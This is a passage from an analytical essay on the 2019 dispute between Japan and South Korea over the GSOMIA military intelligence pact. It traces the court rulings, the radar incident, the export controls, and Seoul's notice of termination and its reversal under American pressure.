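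The workaround was useful but could not replace a link between the ships. The two countries made fewer than one exchange a month, so officials were evidently sharing reports and assessments rather than the continuous radar data a live link would have carried. The direct route could save hours in identifying what North Korea had fired but probably did little to help anyone shoot it down. Yang wrote in late 2022 that the two countries still had no system for sharing information in real time, and Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that they still needed one.

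The slower kind of exchange could be useful. On 2 October 2019, North Korea fired a missile designed for submarines into waters off Japan. Japan at first thought the North had fired two short-range missiles. South Korea sent its own assessment under GSOMIA, which helped Japan correct the mistake, according to Defense News. The difference mattered because a missile that can be launched from underwater is harder to find before launch. This is only one example, though, and South Korea could have sent the same assessment through Washington a little later.

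In the same commentary, Ha argues less convincingly that the pact should be kept because South Korea's Aegis ships missed five launches between May and September 2019, a failure revealed by an opposition legislator. South Korea's navy chief explained that some of the missiles were out of the ships' range, and Japanese radars, limited by the horizon, were not obviously better placed to detect them. South Korea still published an altitude for at least one missile that August, so its other sensors were working. Kim and Nakamura note that after the last of the five launches, on 10 September, the two countries did not use GSOMIA at all.

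Japan's more distinctive contribution was information on the end of a missile's flight, and South Koreans disagreed about its worth. Hong Hyun-ik, in a 2019 report for the Sejong Institute, a South Korean think tank, complained that Seoul had given Japan launch locations, flight paths and human intelligence and had received only the impact points of missiles that flew toward Japan. Shin Beom-chul, an analyst at the Asan Institute, cites the defence ministry in *한일 지소미아 회복이 시급한 이유* ("Why restoring the Korea–Japan GSOMIA is urgent", 2019) as saying that the two sides traded items of equal value. Shin argues that South Korea needs to know how a missile behaves in its final descent even when it lands in the sea, because the North designed its short-range missiles to hit South Korea. Japan also reportedly watched the warhead of a long-range missile break up a few kilometres above the surface in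 2017, beyond the reach of South Korean radar. This suggested that North Korea had not yet learned to protect a warhead from the heat and pressure of re-entry.

South Korea may have sent more than it received, as Hong argues, but it still gained from the exchange because Japan could supply data on the end of the flight, which South Korean radars had trouble seeing. His objection is a stronger argument for seeking better terms than for leaving the agreement.

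Use of the pact in 2019 is better evidence that it was more than a symbol. After the radar incident of December 2018, the two navies stopped visiting each other's ports and skipped their biennial search-and-rescue exercise. Yet according to Aoki's figures, Japan and South Korea exchanged information under GSOMIA four times as often in the first eight months of 2019 as in all of 2018. North Korea's return to missile testing in May gave them information to exchange, but two ministries that were barely speaking presumably would not have shared it unless it had some value.

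Statements by officials are less reliable, because they changed with the politics. Lee Min-hyung (2019), in *Internal discord deepens over GSOMIA nullification*, reports that Defence Minister Jeong Kyeong-doo praised the pact's "strategic value" on 21 August, the day before his government announced that it would leave. A few days later he said the pact was not of great value for exchanging military information. In early September he told the National Assembly that North Korea, China or Russia would welcome the decision, and the prime minister called the remark inappropriate. Jeong's comments can be reconciled, because a pact that carries little information can still matter to adversaries as a sign that two American allies can work together.

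The strongest military argument for GSOMIA was its value in a future war. Mark Esper, then the American defence secretary, called it important for sharing timely information "particularly in times of war", Stars and Stripes reported. American reinforcements for South Korea would pass through bases in Japan, as Shin points out, and Seoul and Tokyo would need to share much more than missile data, including secrets that TISA does not cover. Peacetime counts are therefore a poor guide to how useful the pact would be in a war. Without it, the two governments might not be able to negotiate a new agreement in time once fighting began. GSOMIA was signed 27 years after South Korea first proposed it, and Kim and Nakamura warned that replacing it might take decades.

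This made the pact easy to undervalue in peacetime. A South Korean government that left it in 2019 would have given up roughly ten secret exchanges a year, some of which it could have routed through Washington. The larger loss would have come only in a war, quite possibly under a different president.

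## From the court ruling of 2018 to the notice of termination

The dispute that put GSOMIA at risk began with a lawsuit over wartime work in Japanese steel mills. On 30 October 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Nippon Steel & Sumitomo Metal, now Nippon Steel, to pay 100 million won (about $88,000) to each of four Korean plaintiffs, only one of whom was still alive.

### The forced-labour rulings

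Lee and Lee (2019), in *Yeo Woon Taek v. New Nippon Steel Corporation*, trace the case back to the early 1940s. The plaintiffs, the oldest of them barely out of their teens, answered an advertisement for a steel mill in Osaka, hoping to learn technical skills. They worked in dangerous conditions, under constant surveillance and without time off. Two of them sued in Japan in 1997. The Japanese courts accepted that this was forced labour but treated colonial rule, and therefore the wartime mobilisation law, as lawful. The two men finally lost in 2003. They sued again in Seoul in 2005 with two others, lost twice, and won a reversal from the Supreme Court in 2012.

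In 2018 the court held, by eleven votes to two, that the 1965 settlement did not cover damages for suffering under an unlawful occupation. It also rejected the company's argument that the claims were too old. Until Seoul released records of the negotiations in 2005, Koreans widely believed that the settlement had ended such claims, so the judges thought it an abuse to hold the delay against the plaintiffs. Lee and Lee point out that none of the justices considered individuals' rights completely extinguished, and that Japan's own Supreme Court had taken a similar view in a Chinese forced-labour case in 2007. The practical difference was still large, because Japanese courts would not enforce such a right and South Korean courts now would.

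Japan's foreign minister, Taro Kono, replied the same day. In *Regarding the Decision by the Supreme Court of the Republic of Korea* (2018), he called the judgment "totally unacceptable" and said it overthrew the legal foundation of relations since 1965. He demanded that Seoul remedy a breach of international law, raised the possibility of international adjudication, and set up a new division in his ministry to handle the matter. In *Supreme Court of Korea Decision concerning Drafted Workers* (2018), the company likewise called the decision contrary to the 1965 agreement.

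Reuters' *South Korea says it respects court's decision on Japanese forced labour* (2018) reported that South Korea's foreign ministry answered that the government respected the ruling and would act after considering the overall situation. Officials in Seoul later added that the government could not overrule its own judges because the judiciary was independent. This explained why no South Korean president could simply do what Tokyo asked, but it did not really answer Japan's complaint, since under international law a state is responsible for the acts of its courts as well as its ministers.

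On 29 November the Supreme Court ruled against a second company, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, in favour of ten Koreans. Neither company paid. Lawyers for the first four plaintiffs visited Nippon Steel's headquarters twice without result. On 31 December they asked a South Korean court to seize shares that the company held in PNR, a joint venture with the Korean steelmaker POSCO, and the court agreed. Lee and Lee valued the holding at about 11 billion won. The lawyers did not request a sale then because they still wanted to negotiate, but Japan now had a company's property to protect as well as a legal principle. More plaintiffs sued after the 2018 rulings, and Jiji Press' *S. Korea's Top Court Upholds Damages Ruling against Nippon Steel* reported another final judgment on 12 August 2026, for 80 million won.

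The 2015 agreement on the "comfort women" was failing at the same time. Japan had paid 1 billion yen into a South Korean foundation for the survivors, and both governments had declared the issue resolved "finally and irreversibly". Of the 47 survivors alive at the time of the agreement, 34 accepted payments. Moon's government considered the agreement flawed because it had not reflected the victims' wishes. In November 2018 it announced that it would dissolve the foundation, and it formally did so the following July. Many in Tokyo concluded that a settlement with one South Korean president might not last under the next, while many in Seoul thought Japan kept trying to settle the issue with money.

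### The radar dispute

On the afternoon of 20 December 2018, a Japanese P-1 patrol aircraft came across two South Korean vessels in Japan's exclusive economic zone in the Sea of Japan. The vessels, the destroyer Gwanggaeto the Great and a patrol and rescue ship, were helping a North Korean boat that had drifted out to sea. *MOD's final statement regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel* (2019), published by Japan's Ministry of Defense, states that the destroyer aimed its fire-control radar at the aircraft several times while the aircrew was taking photographs.

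A ship's search radar rotates, so its beam sweeps past an aircraft at regular intervals. A fire-control radar points continuously at one target to measure its position and speed for a missile or gun. The crew of an aircraft in its beam cannot tell whether the ship is about to shoot. In 2014, 21 navies, including Japan's and South Korea's, adopted a code of conduct for encounters at sea that lists aiming such a radar among the actions a commander might avoid.

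The Oman Observer's *Japan accuses S Korea of 'dangerous' radar lock on plane* reported that South Korea's defence ministry first said the destroyer had been operating a radar but had not meant to track any Japanese aircraft. The ministry later denied that the destroyer had aimed its fire-control radar at the aircraft, and demanded that Japan apologise for flying threateningly low over a rescue. Japan said its aircraft had come no closer than about 500 metres, at an altitude of about 150 metres, and had photographed the same destroyer three times since April without a complaint. By Japan's account, South Korean officials replied that if the subject of a threat feels threatened, it is a threat.

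The two sides also disagreed about why the destroyer did not answer the Japanese crew, who had called it on three frequencies to ask what it was doing. South Korea said that reception had been poor and that the ship's operators thought they had heard the words "Korea coast". Japan replied that the sky had been nearly clear and that a training aircraft some 240 km away had heard the call. In January South Korean officials acknowledged that the operators had misheard the call. A misunderstanding on the destroyer seems quite possible, though it would not explain the radar signals that Japan says its aircraft recorded.

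Comparing Japan's recordings of the waves that reached the aircraft with South Korea's data on the ship's radar might have settled the question. Japan would not hand over its frequency data without receiving data in return, but on 27 December, and again at a meeting in Singapore on 14 January, it offered to show its recordings if South Korea disclosed the radar's capabilities and when the ship had used it. South Korea refused, and its spokesman called the proposal "extremely rude". South Korea also declined to listen to the signal, which Japan had converted into sound.

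Each side had good reason to be cautious. Japan's recordings could have shown how well its aircraft detect signals, and details of South Korea's radar, which was still in service, could have helped an opponent jam it. South Korea was arguably being asked for more, since it would have had to describe a weapon system to explain a single incident. Even with GSOMIA in force, each ministry's distrust of the other evidently outweighed its desire for an answer. On 21 January Japan published its final statement, released the sound recording and ended the talks.

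The quarrel led to talk of ending GSOMIA, with suspicion first falling on Japan. Kim Bo-eun reported that Kim Jong-dae, the South Korean legislator who had called the pact useless, said Tokyo might terminate it if the quarrel continued, citing unofficial conversations with senior Japanese officers. Japan did not do so, but military contacts suffered for years. CSIS's *South Korea and Japan Cement Bilateral Security Ties* describes defence relations as "essentially on ice" from 2018 until the two countries' defence ministers met in Singapore on 1 June 2024.

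At that meeting, Minoru Kihara of Japan and Shin Won-sik of South Korea closed the dispute without agreeing on what had happened, and South Korea never withdrew its denial. After a year of working-level talks, the two navies had drawn up a statement of intent on preventing a recurrence, which the Japanese Ministry of Defense records in *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara in Singapore* (2024). The measures included keeping a safe distance between warships and patrol aircraft, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Resolution of Korea-Japan Patrol Aircraft Conflict*. The ministers also agreed to resume defence exchanges. The settlement required only rules for future encounters, which the navies could probably have written in 2019 if their governments had been willing to leave the facts unresolved.

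### Japan's export controls of July 2019

Japan asked South Korea for talks under the 1965 agreement in January 2019 and for arbitration in May, but Seoul accepted neither. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Must Limit Damage from the Japan–South Korea Trade Dispute* (2019) quotes a senior Japanese foreign ministry official warning that a refusal could lead Japan to take "responsive measures". In June South Korea proposed that companies from both countries pay into a fund for the plaintiffs. Japan rejected the idea, under which Japanese companies would have paid for claims that Japan considered settled.

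On 1 July, two days after the Group of 20 summit in Osaka, Japan's trade ministry announced tighter controls on exports of three materials to South Korea. Photoresist is a light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Hydrogen fluoride removes unwanted material from the wafers and cleans them. Fluorinated polyimide is a tough film used in flexible displays. In the table, the world supply figures come from the Heritage Foundation, and the import figures come from *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024).

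| Material | Japan's share of world supply | Japan's share of South Korea's imports, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 92% | 88% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 70% | 32% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 94% | 21% |

The columns differ so much partly because customs categories mix ordinary and advanced grades. South Korea bought most of its hydrogen fluoride from China, for example, but its chipmakers relied on very pure Japanese supplies. The import figures therefore understate how hard it was to replace Japan, and the world supply figures overstate how much trade the new rules affected. In photoresist, the controls mainly covered the type used for extreme-ultraviolet printing, the newest chipmaking method. The controlled grades made up less than 1 percent of the category by quantity.

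Until then, an exporter could send repeated shipments to South Korea under a bulk licence lasting up to three years. From 4 July it needed an individual licence for each contract in the controlled grades of the three materials. CISTEC's *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019) explains that the exporter had to submit the contract and a certificate in which the buyer promised not to use the material for military purposes and to seek consent before re-exporting it. Officials then checked the buyer and the intended use themselves. CISTEC, a Japanese non-governmental body that specialises in export controls, said most reviews would take less than the standard 90 days, but chipmakers had to plan for the possibility of a 90-day wait.

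As Japan's second measure, the cabinet approved South Korea's removal from the whitelist on 2 August, to take effect on the 28th. *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019) reports that the trade ministry had by then received 40,666 public comments, about 95 percent of them in favour. Exporters with only basic internal checks could no longer use the simplest bulk licence for South Korea, but those with stricter checks could use other bulk licences for nearly everything except the three materials. Officials could also demand a licence for an unlisted product if they suspected a military use. South Korea had been the only Asian country on the list, and the trade ministry presented the change as the end of a special favour.

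### Security measure or retaliation

Japan said it had found "inappropriate incidents" in exports to South Korea and that the two countries' export-control officials had not held the talks it had requested. It refused to describe the incidents, citing business confidentiality, but politicians from the ruling coalition were more specific. According to Bloomberg's *Japan Saw 'Serious Inappropriate Incidents' by S. Korea*, Tetsuo Saito claimed on television that Japanese materials had ended up being used for weapons overseas. South Korea's industry minister dismissed such accusations.

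CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019) makes the most detailed public case for Japan, though CISTEC had to infer what the incidents were. The paper lists 156 unauthorised exports of sensitive goods that South Korean authorities had detected since 2015, 70 of them related to chemical or biological weapons. It also finds that South Korean companies re-exported about 4,000 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride to China in 2018, mostly to areas where they had their own factories. Seoul had licensed this trade, but CISTEC argues that Japanese export licences for use in South Korea did not permit it. South Korea also recorded returning 39,650 kg of defective hydrogen fluoride to Japan, but Japanese statistics showed only 120 kg arriving.

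These are reasonable grounds for asking questions, but they fall well short of showing that Japanese hydrogen fluoride reached North Korea. Seoul itself had caught the violations on the list, which is also evidence that its inspectors were working. CISTEC answers that Seoul had not published the offenders' names, so foreign suppliers could not avoid them. That criticism is fair, though a meeting of officials might have dealt with it.

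South Korea called the controls economic retaliation for the court rulings. On 9 July its representatives complained at the World Trade Organization that Japan cited only "damage of trust", as BSS's *S. Korea airs concern over Japan's curbs on exports of tech-related material* (2019) reported. Japan's own officials had lent support to this argument. The day after the announcement, Yoshihide Suga, the chief cabinet secretary, defended the measures on security grounds but also complained that South Korea had offered no satisfactory solution by the Osaka summit. "That, I must say, seriously damaged our relationship of mutual trust," he told reporters, according to the Associated Press (2019). The solution Japan wanted concerned forced labour, which was unrelated to where exported hydrogen fluoride ended up.

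Japan probably had real doubts about South Korea's controls and acted on them when it did because of the rulings. Because the incidents were kept secret, South Koreans saw the rulings as Japan's only motive. In a Realmeter poll on 24 July, 63 percent said they were boycotting Japanese goods, and sales at the clothing chain Uniqlo fell by about 40 percent. Moon promised that South Korea would "never again lose to Japan". In August his government announced it would remove Japan from its own whitelist, and it did so on 18 September, a week after filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization about the three materials.

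### What happened to supplies

Japan approved the first individual licence on 8 August, just over a month after the controls began. By CISTEC's count, reviews for extreme-ultraviolet photoresist took about 30 to 40 days and those for hydrogen fluoride gas about 50 to 90. In October South Korea's trade ministry acknowledged that it had no reports of damage to production.

The controls had mild effects except on hydrogen fluoride. Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of similar chemicals and its sales to other countries. They estimated that the controls cut hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8 percent in the third quarter of 2019, and exports were still well below normal in 2021. They found no comparable fall in photoresist or fluorinated polyimide, but the customs categories they used were broad and could hide a drop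 in the small share of products that the controls covered.

South Korean companies found other sources. Their total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed, as purchases from Taiwan and the United States rose. The value of photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold, mostly because the price per kilogram went up, which suggests that buyers had switched to the advanced type. Samsung reportedly bought it from a Belgian joint venture partly owned by the Japanese company JSR. Some of the lost Japanese trade thus moved to a plant that was partly Japanese-owned but outside Japan's licensing system.

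Little of this was clear in August 2019. Companies feared Japan's discretion in applying the rules more than the rules, since an official could approve one contract and delay the next if relations worsened. Industry representatives told Goodman and colleagues that South Korean buyers would be uncomfortable depending on such a system even if Japan granted the first licences. The controls stayed in place until 2023 and did more lasting damage to Japan's reputation as a supplier than to South Korea's chip production.

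### The announcement of 22 August

Seoul had seemed likely to renew GSOMIA until Japan decided to remove South Korea from its whitelist, according to Connecticut Public's *South Korea To Scrap Military Intelligence-Sharing Agreement With Japan*. On 22 August, Kim You-geun, deputy director of the presidential national security office, announced that South Korea would end the pact. Kim said Japan had alleged that a "breach of trust" created a security problem but had presented no concrete evidence. UPI quoted the statement as saying that, in these circumstances, keeping an agreement for exchanging sensitive military information "does not serve our national interest". The Blue House added that South Korea would continue to cooperate through TISA.

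Kim Hyun-chong, another deputy director, explained the reasoning the next day. GSOMIA depended on "a high level of trust", he said in China Daily's *Seoul quits intelligence agreement with Tokyo* (2019), and Japan's actions had left no justification for keeping it. The argument has some force, because export licensing and intelligence sharing both depend on trusting the recipient to control what it receives. Japan had in effect accused South Korea of failing to keep sensitive chemicals out of the wrong hands. A government that believed this might also hesitate to send South Korea a classified radar track.

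Japan had not hesitated to share intelligence with South Korea. Foreign Minister Taro Kono said in July 2019 that he wanted to continue, and the two countries exchanged information on North Korean missile tests even after Japan decided to remove South Korea from its export whitelist. Export controls and the protection of intelligence also depend on different people, so a chemical company's careless re-export of hydrogen fluoride is little evidence of how well officers in Seoul protect classified documents. South Korea could also have kept the pact and shared less intelligence.

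In *Regarding the Decision by the Government of the Republic of Korea* (2019), Kono protested that export controls and GSOMIA were of a "totally different nature" and accused Seoul of misreading the region's security. Japan had weakened his argument by citing both national security and damaged trust to defend the trade controls. The day before the announcement, he had met his South Korean counterpart, Kang Kyung-wha, in Beijing, and they had agreed to continue talking. On the night of the announcement, he summoned the South Korean ambassador, then told reporters that Japan had not yet received the formal notice and that the court rulings remained the main problem between the two countries.

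The deadline for notice was Saturday 24 August, four days before the whitelist removal took effect, so South Korea could not wait to see whether Japan would go through with it. Giving notice kept the choice open for another three months. On the 28th, the day of the removal, Moon's office repeated that it could reconsider ending GSOMIA if Japan changed course, The Korea Post reported.

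## The ninety-day notice period and South Korea's reversal

South Korea delivered its written notice on 23 August 2019, so GSOMIA was due to expire at midnight on 22 November. For most of the next three months, Seoul and Tokyo repeated their existing positions while American officials publicly urged South Korea to change its mind. South Korea reversed its decision six hours before the deadline.

### American criticism in August

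On the day of the announcement, a Blue House official told reporters that the United States "understands" South Korea's position. A presidential aide added the next day that the two countries' national security councils had discussed GSOMIA by telephone nine times in July and August, The Korea Post reported. American officials quickly contradicted the Blue House. The Pentagon expressed "strong concern and disappointment". A State Department spokesperson said that the decision reflected a "serious misapprehension" of the region's security problems and that Washington had repeatedly told Moon's government how harmful it would be.

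Randall Schriver, then the Pentagon's senior official for the Indo-Pacific, gave a fuller account at a think-tank event that month, transcribed in CSIS's *The Importance of U.S.-Japan-Korea Trilateral Defense Cooperation*. He agreed that the two governments had discussed the pact, including during Defense Secretary Mark Esper's visit to Seoul, but said the Americans "were not forewarned" of the decision itself. Seoul can hardly have misunderstood Washington's view after nine telephone calls. More likely, American officials had politely acknowledged South Korea's grievances, and the Blue House presented this at home as acceptance.

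The criticism became harsher on 26 August, when the State Department warned that ending the pact would complicate South Korea's defence and "increase risk to U.S. forces", according to Stars and Stripes' *South Korea’s exit from intelligence-sharing pact with Japan will complicate defense* (2019). North Korea had carried out seven missile and rocket tests since 25 July, the latest on the day after South Korea gave notice.

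### Visits and warnings in the autumn

Seoul and Tokyo kept talking. Prime Minister Lee Nak-yon went to Japan in October for the enthronement of Emperor Naruhito and gave Prime Minister Shinzo Abe a personal message from Moon. On 4 November the two leaders spoke for 11 minutes at a regional summit in Bangkok, as The AsiaN's *Moon, Abe hold 11-minute separate ‘conversation’ in Bangkok* (2019) reported. Moon's office had said it planned no meeting. Moon suggested high-level talks, according to The Korea Times' *Moon, Abe agree to resolve conflict through dialogue* (2019), and both leaders hoped for progress through diplomats. Neither changed his position on the export controls or GSOMIA.

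American officials appealed mostly to Seoul. On 26 October David Stilwell, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, asked both countries for "creative solutions" but asked only South Korea to return to the pact (The Korea Times, *US steps up pressure to restore GSOMIA*, 2019). On 11 November General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, said that the average American wonders why the United States needs troops in South Korea and Japan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2019) presented his trip as promoting the two alliances, but South Koreans could easily have heard a warning in his remark.

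*South Korea reverses decision to suspend intelligence deal with Japan* (Lee and Takenaka, 2019) reported that President Trump wanted South Korea to pay about $5 billion a year towards the cost of American forces in the country, more than five times what it was paying. Of the South Koreans surveyed by a government-funded institute in Seoul, 96 percent opposed paying more, according to *Poll* (Gallo, 2019). Experts in Seoul feared that Washington would link the cost talks to GSOMIA, according to the Asan Institute for Policy Studies' *Asan Korea Perspective*.

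South Korea's defence ministry denied on 11 November that it was considering a delay, though its spokesperson said the government would reconsider if Japan removed its export controls. Four days later Esper came to Seoul for the two defence ministers' annual meeting. He said friction between the allies helped only "Pyongyang and Beijing", and Moon told him that South Korea's position had not changed. Esper met the Japanese and South Korean defence ministers in Bangkok on 17 November. He and the South Korean minister, Jeong Kyeong-doo, had just postponed a joint air exercise to keep the American talks with North Korea alive, according to The Korea Times' *South Korea, US, Japan defense chiefs meet amid North Korea, GSOMIA tension* (2019). Washington was thus asking Seoul to set aside its dispute with Japan for the sake of military readiness, while also asking it to put the talks with North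 Korea ahead of readiness.

Positions did not visibly soften in the last week of the notice period. On 19 November Moon told a televised town-hall meeting that Japan should help resolve the export controls if it wanted to keep GSOMIA, as Japan Today's *Seoul faces major decision over military pact with Tokyo* reported. American negotiators cut short a meeting in Seoul on troop costs. Hwang Kyo-ahn, leader of the main conservative party, went on hunger strike to demand that the government keep the pact. Kim Hyun-chong, the presidential aide who had defended the notice in August, flew to Washington and reported to Moon on 21 November, according to Xinhua's *ROK keeps military intelligence pact with Japan amid pressure* (2019).

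### What South Koreans told pollsters

Most South Koreans supported ending the pact that November. In August, however, most had called security cooperation with Japan necessary, according to Kim and Kang's Asan Institute brief, *South Korean Attitudes about ROK-Japan Relations on the Rocks* (2019). Xinhua reported the two Realmeter polls in *Over 50% ROK citizens back end of GSOMIA with Japan* (2019) and Gallup Korea's in a later article.

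| Date in 2019 | Pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–20 August | Asan Institute | Do you approve of the government's handling of relations with Japan? | 56% yes, 37% no |
| 19–21 August | Asan Institute | Is security cooperation with Japan, including GSOMIA, necessary? | 52% yes, 28.5% no |
| 6 November | Realmeter | Should the government uphold the termination or renew the pact? | 48.3% uphold, 37.6% renew |
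| 15 November | Realmeter | The same | 55.4% uphold, 33.2% renew |
| 19–21 November | Gallup Korea | Was the decision to end the pact right? | 51% right, 29% wrong |

The Asan Institute finished its August survey the day before the announcement, so respondents were judging cooperation in general. By November, the question was whether to give way to Japan. In 2012 too, more South Koreans called the pact necessary than supported signing it.

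Support for the termination rose seven points between the two Realmeter polls, but the increase is a little uncertain. The second poll had 501 respondents, and if the first was about as large, a difference of up to six points could be due to chance. American pressure evidently did not win the public over in those nine days, and it may have annoyed some people into supporting the termination.

Views also differed by political leaning. In the Asan survey, 63 percent of conservatives called security cooperation necessary, compared with 53 percent of moderates and 43 percent of progressives, Moon's natural supporters. About 79 percent of progressives approved of the government's Japan policy. Kim and Kang report conservative approval as both 34 percent and 62 percent. The higher figure is probably the share who disapproved, since the two add up to nearly 100.

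### The announcement of 22 November

At six in the evening, Kim You-geun, who had announced the end of the pact in August, told reporters that South Korea was suspending its notice of termination. The National Security Council's standing committee had met on two consecutive days. Moon attended the second meeting without chairing it and approved the decision, according to The AsiaN's *South Korea decides to ‘conditionally’ suspend termination of Seoul-Tokyo military pact* (2019).

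South Korea attached the condition that it could end GSOMIA at any time. A Blue House official explained that the government had suspended the effect of the diplomatic document giving notice and could "reactivate" it whenever it chose. Kim said Japan had "expressed its understanding", which is weaker than saying Japan agreed.

South Korea also paused its complaint at the World Trade Organization for as long as talks on export controls went normally. *Seoul holds off on ending GSOMIA* (Choi, 2019) reports that senior trade officials would discuss both the whitelist and the licences for the three chipmaking and display materials. The governments set no deadline for a result. Japan announced that it would keep both trade measures in place in the meantime.

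Most South Korean analysts had expected Moon to let the pact expire because they saw no way for him to renew it without losing face, the Associated Press (2019) reported. Suspending the notice let him keep the pact while still describing its end as already decided. Observers disagreed about how long the pact had been extended. A Japanese editorial, translated in Watching America as *The GSOMIA Extension*, treated the move as an automatic one-year extension, while Botto (2019), in *Japan Must Accept South Korea’s Olive Branch Over GSOMIA Security Pact*, called it a three-month extension.

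The next day, the ninth anniversary of its attack on Yeonpyeong Island, North Korea fired artillery near its western sea border with the South. Five days later it launched two projectiles, which flew 380 km and reached an altitude of 97 km, according to the Asan Institute for Policy Studies' *Asan Korea Perspective*. If the pact had lapsed, Japan and South Korea would have had to exchange any secret data on the launch through Washington.

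### Two accounts of one bargain

By the end of the weekend, the two governments were quarrelling over what they had agreed. On Friday Abe had said that South Korea acted from a "strategic perspective", meaning the need for cooperation against North Korea. Japanese media then reported that he had said Japan made no concessions. On Sunday Chung Eui-yong, Moon's national security adviser, said that if the reports were true, Abe should not have said this.

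Chung also complained that Japan spoke seven or eight minutes after 6 p.m., when the two governments had agreed to announce their steps (Kim, 2019, *Cheong Wa Dae criticizes Abe remarks on GSOMIA*). Japanese media had already published parts of the deal about an hour early, citing unnamed officials. The delay mattered because the South Korean government wanted the public to see the two announcements as an exchange. If South Korea spoke first and Japan then said that little had changed, South Korea would appear to have surrendered.

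Japan and South Korea also disagreed about the trade talks. Japan's trade ministry said the talks would resume because South Korea had shown willingness to improve its export controls. The Blue House called the ministry's announcement "completely different" from what the two sides had agreed, according to Japan Today's *S.Korea, Japan in fresh spat over intelligence deal*. The ministry replied on Twitter that it had coordinated the content with Seoul in advance, as NHK's *Japan refutes S.Korean assertion on trade dialogue* (2019) reported. Chung also denied that South Korea had promised to stop all its proceedings at the World Trade Organization. He said Tokyo had first suggested reconsidering them.

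Chung said Japan had apologised through diplomatic channels for its announcement. A Japanese official denied this in the Japanese daily Yomiuri Shimbun, according to The AsiaN's *South Korea expresses strong regret over Japanese distortion of military pact deal*. Chung repeated the claim to the National Assembly on 29 November, and neither government published a record that would settle the matter. Perhaps a Japanese diplomat expressed regret for the confusion and Seoul called it an apology.

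The most consequential disagreement was over the export controls. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, reported that Japan had mentioned needing one month to lift them, which had apparently persuaded Seoul to keep the pact. Japan's trade ministry denied this. James Schoff of the Carnegie Endowment suggested in The Japan Times (2019) that Japan had probably said only that South Korea could return to the whitelist in a month or so if it first made the changes Japan wanted. A trade ministry official told Japan's ruling party that Japan wanted continued talks, a stronger control system and a law to keep exported materials out of conventional weapons. Schoff's version seems the most plausible, because Japan kept the controls for another three years and Seoul never produced a written promise.

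Japan maintained that the trade talks had nothing to do with GSOMIA. This is hard to believe, because the two governments had planned their announcements for the same minute. But Japan had argued since August that the subjects were unrelated, so it could not openly trade one for the other. Moon needed to show a connection, because he had said for three months that Japan must move first. The negotiators probably left the connection vague so that Japan could deny it and South Korea could point to it.

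### Domestic politics

One explanation for the notice is that Moon's government expected to gain from it at home. The political scientist Andrew Yeo argued this four days after the announcement in Good Authority's *South Korea pulled out of a military intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan* (2019). Moon's approval rating had reached 51.8 percent in late July, its highest in eight months, and a progressive newspaper credited his firmness towards Japan. His Democratic Party had opposed GSOMIA in 2012 and 2016. Yeo also noted that the announcement drew attention away from allegations that the daughter of Cho Kuk, Moon's choice for justice minister, had received undeserved scholarships.

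Public approval of Moon's handling of foreign affairs had also fallen, from 74 percent in May 2018 to 45 percent a year later, after his diplomacy with North Korea stalled, according to poll figures in Ahn's (2019) *The Missing Link in Understanding South Korea's Foreign Policy*. Ahn argues that South Korean presidents suffer badly for ignoring public opinion, as Park Geun-hye did, and that Moon was much more attentive to it.

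If domestic support drove policy, Moon should have given notice when defying Japan was popular and let the pact lapse if defiance stayed popular. The notice fits this fairly well, though a poll on 3 August found only 50.9 percent in favour of Moon's hard line and 45.5 percent against, and the Asan survey does not suggest that the public was demanding an end to security cooperation. Moon's government had also allowed the pact to renew in 2017 and 2018. The theory that Moon gave notice to distract from the Cho scandal is weaker still, since the agreement itself set the 24 August deadline for a decision.

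Public opinion does not explain the retreat, because Moon gave way in a week when voters supported the termination by 51 percent to 29. He may well have feared that moderates would blame him in the April 2020 parliamentary election for damaging the American alliance. But that explanation still depends on American pressure, since it attributes the retreat to voters' concern about Washington.

### A threat aimed at Tokyo or Washington

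Another explanation is that South Korea never much wanted to leave and gave notice to obtain something. If the target was Japan, we would expect Seoul to have made a demand and offered to stay if Japan met it. Officials did this in August and again in November, when they said they would reconsider if Japan lifted its export controls. Cha also thought at the time that Seoul had aimed the notice at Japan, though he warned that it would weaken South Korea's alliance with the United States.

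The threat did not achieve much. Japan kept both the licence requirements and the whitelist decision. Its main concession was to resume export-control talks, which it had itself been requesting and which the two countries had not held for more than three years. The talks gave Seoul a forum in which to raise the whitelist. But if Seoul expected Japan to lift its controls, it had misjudged how much Japan valued GSOMIA, or how long Japan would wait for the Americans to save the agreement.

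Seoul may also have wanted to draw in the United States. Botto writes that South Korea had asked Washington to help with the trade dispute, but that the United States became involved only after the notice. If Seoul was trying to force American mediation, it partly succeeded. Many American officials came, but they mostly asked South Korea to back down. Pacific Forum's *Gaps widen, tensions rise* (2020) concludes that Seoul "underestimated the blowback".

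In August the Blue House said that Washington understood its decision, which counts somewhat against this version. A government trying to alarm Washington would have had little reason to say so. The claim makes more sense if Seoul hoped to confront Japan without a fight with the United States.

From outside, it is hard to tell whether Seoul was bluffing or had decided to leave the pact and later regretted it. Officials denied on 11 November that they were considering a delay, and hinted until the day before the reversal that the pact would expire, but they would have done the same if they were bluffing. South Korea kept the option of staying in the pact open throughout, which a government determined to leave would not have needed.

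### American pressure

Kunihiko Miyake, a former Japanese diplomat, thought American pressure was decisive in South Korea's reversal. In *Was Seoul's decision on GSOMIA strategic?* (The Japan Times, 2019), he wrote that the stream of senior American visitors had cornered Seoul, and he dismissed talk in Tokyo of a "perfect victory" for Japan's firmness. He saw the reversal as a tactical retreat, made partly in the hope that Washington would ask South Korea to pay less for the American troops stationed there.

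South Korea gave way as American pressure peaked, without a matching concession from Japan and against its own public opinion, as would be expected if that pressure caused the retreat. The decision came one day after Kim Hyun-chong reported on his trip to Washington and in the same week as the failed talks on troop costs. Chung denied that Seoul had yielded, but he would have denied it whether or not it was true.

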